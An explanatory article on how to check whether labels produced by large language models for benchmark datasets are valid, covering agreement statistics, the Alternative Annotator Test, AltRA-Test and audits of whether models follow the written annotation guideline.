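# Using a large language model to annotate a benchmark dataset: how to check whether its labels are valid

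## What does it mean for a language model to label a benchmark, and for its labels to be valid?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that researchers use to compare AI models. Each case, or item, has a reference label, the answer the benchmark treats as correct, and a tested model earns its score by matching these labels. For a long time people supplied the labels, but many benchmark builders now get some or all of them from a large language model (LLM), a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that reads and writes text. An LLM used this way is called an LLM annotator. Builders use LLM annotators mostly because they are cheaper than people, but wrong labels produce wrong scores, and a wrong label can look just like a correct one.

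### An example: sentences from a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, took 1,018 traces that an earlier dataset had rated harmful or partly harmful and split them into 56,931 sentences. Each sentence is an item, and its reference label is one of 16 behaviours, grouped as harmful, safety-preserving or neutral. A model taking the test must pick the right behaviour for each sentence.

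The definitions of the 16 behaviours and the rules for borderline cases make up the annotation guideline, which social scientists call a codebook. Under this guideline, the right label for a sentence can depend on what follows it. The sentence "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as Risk Acknowledgement, a safety-preserving behaviour, when a refusal follows. If the trace goes on to supply the harmful content, the same sentence counts as Performative Safety, which belongs to the harmful group. An annotator who labels a disclaimer that introduces harmful instructions as Risk Acknowledgement has described the words reasonably but has committed a guideline violation, because the guideline does not permit that label there.

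Eight people who had passed a screening test on easily confused labels first labelled 691 sentences, settling disagreements by discussion and majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full dataset. For each sentence, it received the original request, the whole trace, the definitions and some of the human-labelled examples. This cost $22.38, or about 0.04 cents per sentence.

Kakkar and colleagues check their labels mainly by comparing how often each label occurs in the human-labelled part and in the machine-labelled whole. The two distributions are very close, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.035 bits on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This is a weak check, because swapping the labels of any two sentences would leave the distribution unchanged, though both labels might then be wrong. The comparison can catch an annotator that uses one label far too often, but not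 one that puts the right number of each label on the wrong sentences.

### The jobs a model can do

Claude was the only annotator for nearly all of HarmThoughts, and its labels became the reference labels without a person looking at them first. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka, 2025) likewise relied on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to put up to three of 20 behaviour labels on each of more than 50,000 sentences. The evidence for these labels is indirect. A separate automatic scorer rated final answers 1.28 standard deviations more harmful when the trace had sentences labelled as detailing a harmful method, and 1.45 standard deviations less harmful when it had sentences labelled as suggesting a safe alternative. This is reassuring about the labels on average, but it doesn't test the label on any particular sentence.

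A model can also suggest labels that people then accept or change. This may sometimes combine the strengths of models and people, but seeing a suggestion tends to pull a reviewer's judgment towards it (anchoring), so the reviewer's approval is weaker evidence that the label is correct than an independent label would be.

People can also label the data first and have the model check their labels. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, recommend this as one use of an LLM, and they note that a mismatch can mean the humans, the model, or both were wrong. They also suggest using the model to pick out the items that most need human review.

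The remaining job is grading answers once the benchmark is in use. When the tested model writes free text instead of picking a label, an LLM judge may grade the answer each time somebody runs the test. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes annotators, which sort text into categories, from judges, which rate or rank work on its quality. Other papers use the terms more loosely. Chacón Menke and colleagues call their annotator an "LLM-as-a-judge", and so does *BiasTrace* (2026), a scheme for labelling the reasoning behind biased answers. The distinction is worth keeping because the two kinds of error have different effects. An annotator labels the benchmark once, before any model is tested, so its mistakes stay in the reference labels used to score every model.

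### Why researchers switched, and the early warning

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made the case for using a language model as an annotator in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They gave ChatGPT (the gpt-3.5-turbo model) the codebooks they had written for their own research assistants, and had it label 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform did the same tasks from the same instructions. The study measured accuracy, the share of items on which a label matches a reference label, which here was the one two trained assistants agreed on. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average, and its labels cost less than $0.003 each, roughly a thirtieth of the price. Later comparisons also found the model cheaper. Baltes and colleagues cite one in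 which GPT-4 finished in two days for $122 what took crowd workers several weeks and $4,508.

Beating crowd workers did not require high accuracy, though. On the relevance tasks, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%, while random guessing between the two labels, relevant and irrelevant, would average 50%.

Accuracy also flatters an annotator when one label is rare. Suppose 10 sentences in 100 are harmful. An annotator that never marks anything as harmful is 90% accurate and completely useless. Two other measures expose it:

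- Precision is the share of the items marked harmful that really are harmful.
- Recall is the share of the really harmful items that the annotator marked.

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This average stays close to the lower of the two, so an annotator cannot get a good F1 just by applying the label to every item. With many labels, researchers often compute F1 for each label and take the plain average, called macro-F1, which gives a rare label as much weight as a common one.

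Pangakis and colleagues reported these measures within months of Gilardi's result, and their findings were less encouraging. They had GPT-4 redo 27 annotation tasks from published social science, using 11 datasets that were not openly available, so the answers were unlikely to be in its training data. Median accuracy was 0.85 and median F1 was 0.707. In nine of the 27 tasks, precision or recall fell below 0.5, which means that more than half of the items GPT-4 marked as positive were wrong, or that it missed more than half of the positive items. The lowest F1 was 0.06. Within a single dataset of political speeches, F1 was 0.811 on one task and 0.259 on another.

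They concluded that an LLM's good performance on one task doesn't show that it will do well on the next, and that anyone who uses an LLM annotator has to compare its labels with careful human labels on the task at hand. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) give a fuller treatment in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* and add that recall exceeded precision in 20 of the 27 tasks. GPT-4 applied a label wrongly more often than it missed one, so it makes a decent first filter if people then review everything it flags. It did worst on tasks that required cultural knowledge or inferences about a conversation.

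GPT-4 is long out of date, so those figures may not hold for the models of late 2026, and the debate has moved on too. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) treats the question of whether LLMs can assign labels to text as answered, but it leaves open what those labels measure.

### Correcting for chance

Precision and recall treat one set of labels as the truth. Often neither set is reliable enough for that, so researchers instead measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same label. Like accuracy, raw agreement can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. If nearly every item is harmless, two annotators who guess "harmless" almost every time will usually agree.

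Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator used each label as often as they actually did but assigned labels independently of the other. Suppose a person and a model label the same 100 sentences, each marks 10 as harmful, and 5 sentences are marked harmful by both.

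| | Model: harmful | Model: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Person: not harmful | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 sentences, so p_o = 0.90. By chance, both would mark a sentence as harmful with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so p_e = 0.82. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement above chance they achieved, which is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If the person's labels are correct, the model's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, despite the 90 per cent agreement.

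Kappa depends on how common each label is, so comparing it across benchmarks can be misleading. Suppose the person and the model each mark 50 of the 100 sentences as harmful, with 45 in common. They still disagree on 10 sentences, but chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80. Some papers also describe kappa with verbal grades such as "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). Two statisticians, Landis and Koch, proposed these grades in 1977 based on their own opinion. Whether any cutoff can justify replacing human annotators is a separate question that has its own tests.

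Cohen's kappa takes exactly two annotators. Fleiss' kappa handles more, and it was 0.74 and 0.80 for the two groups of people who labelled the first HarmThoughts sentences. Krippendorff's alpha (α) is more flexible still. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing among such measures, recommends it where some annotators skipped some items, or where labels form a scale and a near miss should cost less than a wide one. It counts disagreement:

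α = 1 − D_o / D_e

In the example, the observed disagreement D_o is 0.10. The expected disagreement D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ, given that 20 are "harmful" and 180 are not. The two-label formula in *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing private information from documents, gives 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is then 0.447, slightly above kappa.

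A single agreement figure for a whole set of labels can hide large differences between them. In *BiasTrace*, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 reached kappas between 0.64 and 0.84 with human annotators on labels such as Overthinking, but only 0.30 to 0.46 on two others. The researchers dropped two more labels because agreement stayed below 0.3. The safety benchmark *TRACE* (2026) reports a pooled kappa of 0.84 for 1,000 items that people labelled again, but a pooled figure can't show whether agreement varies this much between labels. Sample size matters too. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of current practice, found a case where the human labels covered only 50 of 68,000 posts. If one post in ten is positive, such a sample holds about five positives, which is too few to support much of a conclusion, whatever statistic is used.

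### Consistent and wrong

Every agreement measure primarily measures reliability, which is how consistently different annotators or repeated runs produce the same labels. Validity is whether the labels record the property that the task definition names. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) illustrates reliability by comparing a mercury thermometer, whose readings repeat to within 0.1 °C, with a less reliable infrared one, whose readings vary by 0.4 °C. If the mercury thermometer's scale were printed two degrees too high, its readings would be just as consistent, but they would all be wrong by two degrees.

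Reliability among human annotators is some evidence that their labels are valid. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, reason that people who agree consistently have internalised a similar understanding of the guideline, and they call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity. Agreement between two runs of one model is much weaker evidence. The runs share the same training and tendencies, so their agreement mostly shows how little randomness the settings allow. Baltes and colleagues warn that a reliable LLM might still be consistently inaccurate.

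In Gilardi's study, two ChatGPT runs gave the same label 91% of the time at the default setting and 97% with less randomness, while the trained assistants agreed with each other 79% of the time. ChatGPT's accuracy on the relevance tasks was 59% to 83%, so it evidently repeated most of its mistakes. Self-agreement can still help in choosing which items a person should check. When Pangakis and colleagues ran GPT-4 at least seven times per text, its labels were 19.4 percentage points more accurate where all runs agreed than where they did not. Pangakis and Wolken nevertheless reject self-agreement as a measure of quality, because a label may vary between runs due to a poor annotator, an ambiguous text or the randomness setting.

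Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) report an extreme case in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*. They had the model Qwen3.5-397b rate 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation, from 0 to 5, for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99, where 1 means identical scores. But the ratings had correlations of only 0.03, 0.18 and 0.10 with the same respondents' answers to survey questions on these topics. The model was rating how prominently a text voices a concern, while the survey questions were about how strongly the respondent holds it, and organisations write to regulators with an audience in mind. The ratings could therefore be a good measure of public rhetoric even if they are a poor measure of private attitudes, so labels can only be called valid or invalid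 for a stated property.

Different models can also share an error. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to diagnose why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the human reference labels at only 0.524 to 0.597. All three leaned towards diagnosing a gap in the pupil's understanding. When they chose "not enough information" they were usually right (precision 0.867), but they chose it far too rarely (recall 40%). The human labels are also uncertain, since the two raters agreed at only 0.588 before they settled 29 disputed items by discussion. However, random noise in those labels would not explain why three models from three companies err in the same direction.

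In one of those excerpts, the pupil's answer breaks off mid-step, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. If the pupil really had one, the label would be true, but nothing in the text would support it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) treats support from the text as a separate requirement, called evidential validity, which ordinary comparisons with correct answers do not test. If a benchmark measures what a model can infer from a text, a label that the text doesn't support is a bad label even when it happens to be true.

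Some categories have no single correct interpretation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) gives the example of hate speech, where people's reasons for disagreeing are informative, and where an LLM annotator's higher agreement may only mean that one contested interpretation has replaced the others. A model and a person can therefore have a high kappa while applying a definition that many other people would reject.

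## How closely must the model agree with human annotators?

Even when everyone accepts the definition of a label, benchmark builders must decide how closely a model has to agree with people before it can label the rest of the data. One measure is the model's accuracy against the majority vote, which is the label that most of the human annotators chose. To interpret that accuracy, researchers need to know how well a person would score on the same items. Without that comparison, the fixed threshold that many would like, such as 80%, means little.

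### The trouble with a fixed threshold

People disagree with the majority vote too, and how often depends on the task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses ten datasets in which several people labelled each item. Pairs of crowd workers agreed 86% of the time on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but only 33% of the time on which of 16 relations links two words, such as "shark" and "sharp". An 80% threshold would be too lenient for the reviews and far too strict for the word pairs.

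Scoring a person and a model against the same majority vote is also unfair, because the person's own label counts towards the vote. Suppose three people and a model each label yes-or-no items correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each person will match the people's majority vote on 84% of the items, but the model will match it on only about 74%, even though it is just as accurate.

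Rare labels also make agreement harder to interpret. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,801 requests, each combining an image with text, to test whether models respond safely. GPT-4o rated how harmful each request was and served as the LLM judge, deciding, for example, whether a response was relevant to the request. To check both jobs, Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the majority votes of 35 annotators, who each labelled 20 random samples.

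| What GPT-4o labelled | Raw agreement with the vote | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity of the request | 93.9% | 0.901 |
| Relevance of the response | 93.3% | 0.630 |

Raw agreement is almost the same in both rows, but kappa, which corrects for chance, is much lower for relevance. Shi and colleagues attribute this to imbalance, since most responses were relevant. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 82% for relevance and 38% for severity. On relevance, agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most about 18 percentage points, and GPT-4o's exceeded it by about 11.

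Shi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's judgement is comparable to that of human experts. But they measured only how well it agrees with the experts' vote, not how well one annotator agrees with the others, so even the kappa of 0.901 can't establish that the model is comparable to an expert.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues replace the threshold with a comparison between the model and a person. Their Alternative Annotator Test measures whether the model matches a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least two annotators, but they recommend three or more, because with two it shows only which of them the model resembles. The steps are:

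1. Hold out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the held-out person.
2. Find how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's (ρ_f), and how often the person's share is at least as high as the model's (ρ_h). A tie counts for both.
3. Choose a margin, ε, for how much worse the model may be, given that it is cheaper. Test whether the model falls short of the person by less than this margin.
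4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests, since more tests mean more lucky passes.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators against whom the model passes. If it is at least 0.5, the model may replace a human annotator.

Suppose that on 100 items the model and the held-out person tie 80 times, the model is closer to the other annotators 8 times, and the person is closer 12 times. Then ρ_f is 0.88 and ρ_h is 0.92, so the model is behind by 0.04. With a margin of 0.15, the t-test that Calderon and colleagues use gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the model wins against this person, but with a margin of 0.1 the p-value rises to about 0.09 and the model doesn't win.

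The direction of the test matters. The null hypothesis, which holds unless the data count strongly against it, is

ρ_f ≤ ρ_h − ε

The null hypothesis is that the model is worse than the person by at least the margin. The model passes only if the data reject this, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use the model. An ordinary test for a difference would wrongly put the burden on whoever doubts the model. With 20 items, hardly any difference is statistically significant, and a researcher could easily mistake that for evidence that the model is as good as a person. Under the Alternative Annotator Test, a small sample makes the model fail, which means only that the data can't rule out the null hypothesis.

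Calderon and colleagues describe a win as a significant advantage over the annotator once cost is considered. Because cost counts, the model in the example wins even though it is slightly worse than the person.

### How much the margin decides

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They accept any other value that the researcher can justify. When they tested four models at a range of margins, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and nearly every model failed below 0.05. A pass therefore means very little unless the researchers report the margin, ideally one they chose before seeing the results.

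The margin is most lenient when the model is compared with the most expensive annotators. This makes sense for a researcher deciding whether to pay for another expert, but less sense for a benchmark, because a wrong reference label does the same damage no matter how much a correct one would have cost.

The main experiments used six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and on nine of the ten datasets at least one model passed with some prompt. These four results show how little accuracy alone predicts:

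| Task | Agreement between two people | Margin | Model | Accuracy against the vote | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 33% | 0.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39% | 0.5 (pass) |
| Framing of climate articles | 79% | 0.15 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69% | 1.0 (pass) |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 66% | 0.2 | GPT-4o | 68% | 0 (fail) |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 86% | 0.1 | Mistral 7B | 78% | 0.1 (fail) |

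A model with 39% accuracy passed and one with 78% failed. The first passed because the crowd workers were so inconsistent that it was no worse than many of them. A benchmark built on such labels would be poor whether the model or the workers supplied them. The failure at 78%, on chatbot conversations, is hard to interpret because most of those items had labels from only two experts, so holding one out left a single person to compare the model with.

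A model can pass on a dataset as a whole and still fail on particular labels. When the models rated images of skin lesions, they all passed for colour features but had trouble with shape features, such as an irregular border. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing each aspect separately. This gets expensive for a benchmark with many labels, because each label needs enough items of its own.

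### Ways to pass without being good

Imbalanced labels can also make this test unreliable. In SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, the experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A model that gave every summary the top score would tie with the held-out person on at least 89% of them, and would pass. Mistral 7B came close to doing this. Its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts', but it passed on consistency, with a far higher advantage over the experts than the other models had.

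The remedy is to weight each item in inverse proportion to how common its majority label is. If 10 sentences in 100 are harmful, each harmful sentence gets a weight of 10 and each of the others gets about 1.1, so the two labels contribute equally to the result. With these weights, an LLM annotator that never marks anything as harmful can no longer pass through ties alone.

Researchers can also make the test easier to pass by recruiting poor annotators. If the annotators are careless enough, a mediocre model will agree with the group more closely than they do. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't fully prevent this. They recommend publishing the human labels and reporting how well the annotators agreed. If agreement was low, they also recommend using more items and a margin below 0.1.

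When there is only one expert, you can't hold out one annotator and compare them with the rest. In this case, Calderon and colleagues treat the expert's labels as correct, recruit some non-experts, and test whether the model matches the expert about as well as the non-experts do.

Researchers were comparing models and cheaper workers with expert labels before the formal test existed. In 2023, Pan and colleagues compared GPT-4 and crowd workers in this way for MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents behave ethically in text-based games. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024), which reused the benchmark, reports that it contains 134 games and 572,322 scenes, each annotated for violations such as lying, trespassing and physical harm. No expert could read that many scenes, so it made sense to compare GPT-4 with crowd workers, the realistic alternative. But the comparison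 could only show which of the two was better, and as with Gilardi's tweets, the better annotator might still be wrong too often for the purpose.

### AltRA-Test: swapping one label per item

To run the Alternative Annotator Test, researchers must know who gave each label, and each annotator should have labelled at least 30 of the test items. Crowd workers often label only a few items, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. For *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) collected 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and 11 did not meet the requirements of the existing tests. Their alternative, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't use the annotators' identities.

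One test uses resampling to measure how agreement changes when the model replaces a human annotator. In each round, a program draws a random set of items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates the agreement among these labels, normally as Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three labels on every item with the model's label and calculates the agreement again. If the model's labels reflect the judgments the annotators share, agreement should hardly fall, and it may even rise.

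The permitted fall depends on how much the people disagree among themselves. For panels of three, the margin is

ε = 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

where R_h is the agreement of the all-human panels. If people agree at 0.60, the margin is 0.04, and the mixed panels must stay above 0.56. If people agree at 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. This suits both clear-cut tasks and subjective ones, and it leaves the researcher less freedom to pick a convenient number.

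The null hypothesis is again that the model is not good enough. Here, that means the swap lowers agreement by at least the margin ε, or R_m + ε ≤ R_h, where R_m is the agreement of the mixed panels. To pass, the model must stay within the margin in about 95% of the rounds.

The factor of 0.1 comes from simulations in which Omar and colleagues knew the correct labels and set the error rates of the human annotators and the model. With 200 items, models that made fewer mistakes than the annotators passed 98% of the time, and models that made more passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the better models passed 88% of the time. On tasks with only two labels, they passed 82% of the time even with 200 items. Many safety labels are yes-or-no, so people building safety benchmarks should plan for larger samples.

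One of the real datasets, CIFAR-10H, also has known answers to check against. It consists of small photographs of things such as animals and vehicles, which people label correctly 94% of the time on average. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on it. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where a correct answer exists, though recognising a frog is a much clearer task than judging whether a sentence is harmful.

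### What happened with newer models

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Because some models don't accept images, audio or video, there were 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, where the model reasons before it answers, 71 pairs passed (35%). When each model used its best prompt for each dataset, 95 passed (47%).

The higher figure is probably slightly inflated, because each model had up to five attempts, and the best score from several attempts on the same items partly reflects luck. A benchmark builder who tries several prompts should test the best one on human-labelled items that weren't used to choose it.

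Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. With the default prompt, every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments, the severity of hate speech, the quality of image captions or the intensity of loneliness. On loneliness, agreement was 0.90 among the people and fell to 0.61 in panels that included the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. Its results on those 16 would have been a poor predictor of its results on the other four, which fits what Pangakis and colleagues found with GPT-4 in 2023.

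In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, including the model's label raised agreement, so the model was closer to the common view than a typical annotator. In another 12, agreement fell slightly but stayed within the margin. In four other cases, agreement held steady or rose, but the model still failed because the result was too uncertain.

About 100 items are often enough for a model to pass. Models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110, although this varied with the model and the task. That figure covers only models that eventually passed, so a failure with 100 items may just mean that the sample was too small.

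Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Below that level, the margin becomes generous and there is little agreement to lose. In their simulations, a model that assigned labels at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed in 62% to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Agreement was only 0.01 in a real dataset where people chose which of two synthetic voices sounded more natural. A model that passes on such data is about as good as the annotators, but they barely agree with one another. Changing the annotator won't help because the problem is the task or the guideline.

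### What a pass leaves open

Both tests use human labels as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the model shares with the annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority label, even when the majority is wrong.

A model can even fail because it gives the correct label where human annotators tend to share an error. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators whose errors tended towards the same wrong label on each item. Models that made fewer errors than these annotators always passed if they had the same tendency, while equally accurate models without it passed 91% of the time.

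Averaging can also hide minority views. Omar and colleagues looked at DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, and divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels were drawn from all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within every group. The other three failed among the Latinx raters, and one of those failed in two further groups. The failures were narrow, and 13 tests give a model many opportunities to fail by chance, so this is weak evidence against those three models. It does show that a model that passes with all raters pooled may still fail within a group.

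Testing each group separately requires at least three labels per item from that group, and few benchmarks have that many. A stricter version of AltRA-Test works without group labels. It fails any model that raises agreement too much, because that model's labels may not reflect real differences of opinion. This version needs far more data, and with 300 items it passed simulated models that were exactly as error-prone as the human annotators only 52% of the time.

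Finally, neither calculation checks the labels against the annotation guideline. The annotators and the model may have read it carefully, or they may have relied on the everyday meaning of the label. If they all gave the label Risk Acknowledgement to the disclaimers in HarmThoughts that introduce harmful instructions, agreement would be perfect and the model would pass, even though every one of those labels would violate the guideline.

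## Does the model apply the written guideline or its own idea of the category?

An LLM annotator can give the right label without using the guideline, because its own idea of the category often leads to the same answer. The two answers can differ, though, because researchers define even familiar categories such as protest in different ways. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares the definitions behind four political datasets. ACLED, a widely used dataset on violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes events with violent protesters. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, sets no minimum size and includes violent protests. The right label for "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" therefore depends on which guideline applies.

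A model that relied on the everyday meaning of "protest" would label that sentence the same way under both guidelines. It would also label a large, peaceful march against a government correctly under both. If most items in a validation sample are this easy, a high score is weak evidence that the model used the definition. Human annotators would probably ask whether violence or labour strikes count, but a model tends to output a plausible label instead. Halterman and Keith call this failing silently.

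The model's errors sometimes reveal what it relied on. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) read a sample of answers from Mistral-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters. When a sentence from a party platform called for more education funding, the model's first choice was the welfare label, although the guideline explicitly excludes education from that category. For a news article with the word "rally" in its first sentence, the model chose the label Rally, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. A model may also copy the label of the worked example that looks most like the item.

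### Changing the guideline to see what the model uses

The label's name, definition and worked examples normally lead to the same answer, so accuracy can't show which of them the model relied on. Researchers separate their effects by changing one part of the guideline and having the model label the same items again.

| Change to the guideline | What happens if the model follows the guideline |
|---|---|
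| Replace label names with neutral codes, such as LABEL_1 | Each item gets the code attached to the right definition |
| Reverse the order of the entries | No labels change |
| Remove a definition, clarification or example | Labels that depended on that part get worse |
| Add an arbitrary exclusion rule | Labels change only on the items that the rule excludes |
| Attach each definition to a different label name | Labels follow the definitions to their new names |

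Halterman and Keith tried all of these on 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan. For the exclusion rule, they added a note that a category does not apply to documents that discuss an elephant, and added a remark about elephants to the documents. Each item has four versions, with or without the note and with or without the remark, and the model must get all four right. It should reject the label only when both the note and the remark are present. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on this test, and also did worse when the label names were neutral or swapped.

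Mistral-7B generally did worse as clarifications and examples were removed from the guideline, so it was using some of them. But it did better with the label names alone than with the names and their definitions, which suggests that the definitions weren't helping it.

A lower score with neutral names shows that the model benefits from the descriptive names, but not that it ignores the definitions. A good label name is a legitimate part of a guideline, and keeping track of 12 arbitrary codes is an extra task that could lower the score.

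### Better guidelines help, but the labels stay unstable

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tests guidelines for a task where the everyday meaning of a word is often misleading. The annotator reads a news report and chooses one of 15 labels for what one political actor did to another. If an activist announces a hunger strike, the label is Threaten. If he carries it out, the label is Protest, and if he ends it after negotiations, the label is Yield. All three reports contain the words "hunger strike", so a model that always gives those words the same label will get at least two of the reports wrong.

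Four open-weight models labelled the reports with increasing amounts of guidance. Their mean macro-F1 was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with examples and rules for borderline cases as well. The guideline clearly improved the labels.

However, reversing the order of the entries in the fullest guideline changed 21.2% of the labels on a sample of 312 reports. Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, because nearly as many labels became incorrect as became correct. A benchmark builder who compared only the accuracy figures would wrongly conclude that order didn't matter.

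When neutral codes replaced the label names, the models reached an F1 of 0.519 with full definitions, against 0.152 with worked examples but no full definitions. This F1 is an average that gives common labels more weight. The models could therefore use definitions well when the names gave no help. When the researchers attached the definitions to the wrong names, F1 fell to 0.081. In one case, they put the definition of a threat under the name Aid, and a model still labelled a North Korean threat as Threaten instead of Aid.

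That last result is hard to interpret, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They renamed the entries but left the original names in the general instructions and in some definitions. A model that answered with an original name may have been relying on the name's everyday meaning or following an instruction that still used the name.

### The reassignment audit

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used the three datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared, which cover protest events in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party platforms. In each round, they attached every definition to a different label's name without changing its wording. They recorded which pairing of names and definitions each answer matched, making the reassignment test more informative.

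Suppose that the name March now carries the definition of a rally, and that people originally labelled an article as Rally. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Definition:** the model answers March, as the reassigned guideline requires.
- **Original:** the model answers Rally, as the old guideline required.
- **Other:** the model gives some other valid label.
- **Invalid:** the answer contains no label from the list.

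Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 documents from each dataset under ten different rearrangements, with these average results:

| Dataset | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party platforms | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

The model matched the original label more often than the supplied definition on every dataset. It matched the definition at close to the rate expected from random guessing, which is 12.5% with the eight protest labels, 8.3% with the 12 violence labels and 2% with the 49 platform labels.

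On political violence and party platforms, most answers matched neither mapping, so we can't conclude that the model simply ignored the definitions and used the names. Some of these answers are ordinary mistakes, since Mistral-7B had a weighted F1 of only about 0.55 on political violence and 0.42 on party platforms even with the correct guideline. Others may come from the conflict between names and definitions, if each led the model toward a different label. The audit can't separate these causes because it only identifies which mapping an answer matches.

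### Fine-tuning and worked examples

The usual remedy for a model that labels poorly is fine-tuning, which means training it further on items that people have labelled. In *Codebook LLMs*, fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on political violence from 0.53 to 0.82.

Mishra and colleagues repeated their audit after fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points. Adherence to the reassigned definitions fell for both models on protest events, showed no reliable change in three cases, and rose only for Llama on party platforms, by 2 points. Performance with the correct guideline improved in all six cases, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed that adherence mostly failed to improve.

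This is to be expected, because every training example used the original mapping. The model could therefore learn the task without using the definitions. If the builder later revises the guideline, the fine-tuned model may keep applying the old one. *CoPE* (2025) describes a training method meant to prevent this. It pairs similar content with conflicting policies, so the model can label each item correctly only by using the policy supplied with it.

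Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect to fine-tuning. When Mishra and colleagues used Mistral-7B to classify reports of political violence, they gave it the 20 labelled examples most similar to each report, and weighted F1 rose from 0.548 to 0.774. But a simple vote among the labels of those 20 examples, without a language model, scored 0.760, so the labels alone were enough to get most of the improvement.

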